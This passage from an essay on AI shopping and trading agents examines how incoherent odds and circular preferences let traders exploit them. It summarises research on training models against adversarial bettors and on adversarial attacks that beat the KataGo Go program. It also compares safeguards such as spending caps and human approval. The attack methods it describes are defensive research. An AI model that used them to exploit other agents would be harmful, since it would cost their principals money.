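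The effect of the training also mostly held when the wording changed. Dragonevskiy repeated the training with Phi-3.5, a model from another family, and then replaced the Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with one for "it is false that". The median profit rose from almost nothing to 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model that had never faced the bettor. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned to react to one phrase, but Dragonevskiy tested only one new phrase, and a trader can try thousands.

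The results carried over less well to the 7-billion-parameter model. Across four runs, the profit from opposites fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit from switching formats fell by about half. One run collapsed, with 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Four later runs with adjusted penalties avoided the collapse, so the method probably needs retuning for each model size. Nobody has shown that it works on models as large as those behind commercial agents.

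In these experiments, the program that chose the bets already knew which claims were related, which a real trader would have to find out. Dragonevskiy therefore trained a small network to choose among eight bets, four of which could never guarantee a profit, without telling it which. The network learned to put 75% of its money on the other four, and training the model against it produced about as much coherence as training against the original program. But the network only chose from a fixed list of bets. To imitate a real trader, a developer would need a bettor that could also come up with the claims.

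Software outside the model can remove some of these flaws without any training. Dragonevskiy adjusted each related pair of the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent probabilities. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims and their opposites, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for claims asked in two ways. An agent that adjusted its odds this way before quoting them would be safe from Dutch books on those pairs. But it would have to know which claims were related, and the adjustment might move the more accurate odds towards the less accurate ones.

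The models in these experiments judged whether simple statements were true. None of the experiments tested preferences, such as choices between products, so it remains unknown whether similar training would remove a preference cycle.

### Training on what actually happened

A developer might not need a bettor. True probabilities are coherent, so training a model to forecast accurately should also remove some of its incoherence. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They turned news articles into about 52,000 questions with known answers, such as who would take up a particular post. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to name the most likely answer and say how probable it was. The model was rewarded for being right and for giving a suitable probability, with no separate reward for coherence.

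The researchers then gave the model ten kinds of consistency check on events up to 2028. Arbitrage violations, a measure related to but different from arbitrage profit, decreased for nine of the ten. The paper's main text reports a 44% improvement, but its detailed results show the average falling from 0.031 to 0.026, or about 15%. The smaller figure is more credible because it matches the averages of the ten separate checks.

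The exception was the most basic check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Violations of this check rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063, while violations involving two events happening together fell by 75%. This may be because almost all the training questions asked for one name and its probability. Only about 2,000 extra questions had yes-or-no answers, so the model had little practice at judging whether something would *not* happen. Dragonevskiy's bettor targeted this weakness and almost eliminated it. Training on outcomes thus made the model more coherent overall but easier to exploit through this one inconsistency, which is enough for a trader.

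### Why a developer can't check everything

A developer could in principle keep checking until no contradictions remained. This is easy for a small set of related events. The 14 events in Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts depended on which of four ranges the return fell into, so a computer had to check only four outcomes. But 30 separate yes-or-no claims can be true or false in more than a billion combinations. As Dragonevskiy notes, checking a set of probabilities for coherence is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case.

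A developer can check small groups of claims instead, but may miss contradictions that appear only in larger groups. Suppose an agent says there is a 90% chance that exactly one of shares A and B will rise, and gives the same probability for B and C, and for A and C. Any two of these forecasts can be true together, so checking them in pairs would reveal no contradiction. But at least two of the three shares must move the same way, so the three forecasts can't all be true. A trader can sell the agent three tickets for 90 cents each, one per forecast, that pay $1 if the forecast is true. The trader collects $2.70 and pays out at most $2.

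The same difficulty limits traders, so an agent only needs, to be safe in practice, to be coherent on the groups of claims that traders can feasibly search. If cheaper computing let traders search larger groups, an agent that had been safe could become exploitable without changing.

Preference cycles are easier to check for. Andrews points out that a computer can quickly test any finite list of purchases. But the list of things an agent might buy keeps growing, and a test that finds no cycles among this year's phones doesn't cover next year's.

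### Repairs to Go programs

People have been finding and repairing exploitable flaws in programs that play the board game Go since at least 2022. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest freely available Go program. The researchers trained a second program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play well. The second program could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its internals, much as a seller could query the model behind a shopping agent.

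The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead) and took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule forbidding early passes. KataGo could no longer lose that way, and it played about as well as before.

Researchers ran the attack again on the repaired version of KataGo and found a more serious flaw. KataGo misjudged large groups of its own stones that formed a ring, and let the attacker capture them. The new attacker won 95.7% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to beat the best human players, though the attacker lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the trick too, and it worked on several other top Go programs from different developers. Similarly, models from different companies often choose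 the same wrong answers.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on positions with such rings. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without any search. On that result alone, the repair would have looked successful.

But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the repaired programs. They also tried two repairs of their own: nine alternating rounds of attack and repair, and a different type of neural network. The table gives each program's losses to an attacker trained after the repair. It starts with Wang and colleagues' rule against passing. More search makes Go programs stronger, so only rows with the same amount of search are comparable.

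| Repair | Games lost to a new attacker | Search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passes | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| More such training, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People who know about rings can easily defend against all these variations, but KataGo seemed to learn each one separately. Another attack, which was entirely new, led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

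The repairs made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which would discourage a trader who had to pay for each search. But a new attacker, trained against the final version with less than 5% of the computing used to produce that version, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move.

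It isn't clear whether KataGo still has the flaw. Its public update log, which runs to April 2026, lists much stronger versions but doesn't mention rings, and greater strength didn't prevent the flaw before. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of 432 versions of one attack on six defended game-playing and control programs other than KataGo. The most damaging versions mostly differed from program to program. A developer that tests a repair only with old attacks may miss the ones that now work best, and so overrate the repair.

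### What doesn't carry over from Go

A Go program can lose without being incoherent. KataGo always prefers winning to losing, and it lets its ring of stones die because it misjudges the position. It is more like an agent that mistakes a bad laptop for a good one than an agent with circular preferences. The Go results are therefore stronger evidence that exploitable mistakes are hard to remove than that incoherence is.

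Incoherence may be easier to remove than flaws in a Go program in one respect, because a computer can find every possible Dutch book against a small set of odds and then confirm that a repair has left none. An agent that only ever quoted odds on the same 14 events could therefore be completely safe from Dutch books. Nobody can calculate perfect play in Go, so the only way to look for a program's flaws is to attack it, and no program can be guaranteed not to lose.

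An agent can also refuse a trade that looks suspicious, whereas KataGo has to answer each move. But Go has fixed rules and a limited number of legal moves, while a seller can word an offer in countless ways. Dragonevskiy's models gave different odds when only the format of a question changed.

The largest difference is that Go has a correct result to aim for. KataGo's developer knows that losing the ring is a mistake. A developer who finds an agent preferring A to B, B to C and C to A knows that something is wrong, but not which preference to change. Reversing the last makes A the agent's favourite, reversing the first makes it B, and reversing the second makes it C. All three repairs are coherent and bring Andrews's penalty to zero. Only the principal can say which is right, and may never have thought about it.

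### Safeguards on a three-item cycle

If repairs are this uncertain, a principal might prefer a safeguard that limits losses whatever the agent's preferences are. Suppose an agent with these circular preferences starts with headphones A and will pay $2 for each swap it likes among pairs A, B and C. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and repeats the cycle for as long as the agent accepts.

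Now the principal caps the agent's spending on swaps at $15 a month. The agent makes seven swaps, pays $14 and ends the month with pair C. When the cap resets, the trader offers B for C, and the agent pays another $14 over the next month. After a year, it has made 84 swaps, lost $168 and got back the pair it started with. The cap has limited the loss to $15 a month, but the agent will accept the same offers next year because its preferences haven't changed. A limit of $15 per payment wouldn't reduce the loss at all, since each payment is only $2.

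A second safeguard is the earlier rule against paying to get back something the agent has given up. The agent swaps A for C and C for B, then refuses to pay for A. It loses $4 instead of $14, but is left with B when it would still rather have A. The trader can take another $4 with three different products, or make the cycle longer. With ten versions of the headphones in a circle, the agent would pay for nine swaps, or $18, before it reached one it had owned. To follow the rule, the agent must also remember past swaps and recognise pair A when the trader sells it under another name.

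Human approval can stop a money pump before the first payment, but only if the person sees the pattern. Each request, such as "Pay $2 to swap these headphones for a pair you like better?", is reasonable on its own. A person who saw only the latest request might approve all 84, and spending even half a minute on each would take 42 minutes. If each request also listed the previous swaps and the total paid, most people would probably notice the pattern by the third. The person's preferences might be inconsistent too, but the experiments on human choosers suggest that people learn quickly when someone shows them how the trades fit together.

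| Response | Lost to the first cycle | What the trader can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $15 a month | $14 a month | Repeat the same offers next month |
| No paying for items already given up | $4 | Use new products or a longer cycle |
| Approval without a history of swaps | Whatever the person approves | Keep each fee small |
| Approval with a history of swaps | Probably $4 or less | Use several sellers, so that the history looks ordinary |
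| Making the agent prefer A to C | Nothing | Look for a cycle among other products |

Only the last response makes the agent more coherent, but just for these three products. It is also the only one that would make the agent choose the wrong headphones every time if the principal actually preferred C. A cap doesn't carry this risk, but it can block a useful purchase late in the month.

Safeguards can still help make agents coherent if somebody uses the information they produce. When a rule stops an agent from paying to get back headphones it gave up an hour ago, the software can record that the agent chose the swap and the rule blocked it. That record points to a possible preference cycle, at a cost of $4. If the developer receives such records from thousands of copies of the agent, it can find out which products are involved and ask principals what they want. If the software deletes the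 record, the cycle stays in the model, and the next agent without the rule will lose money because of it.
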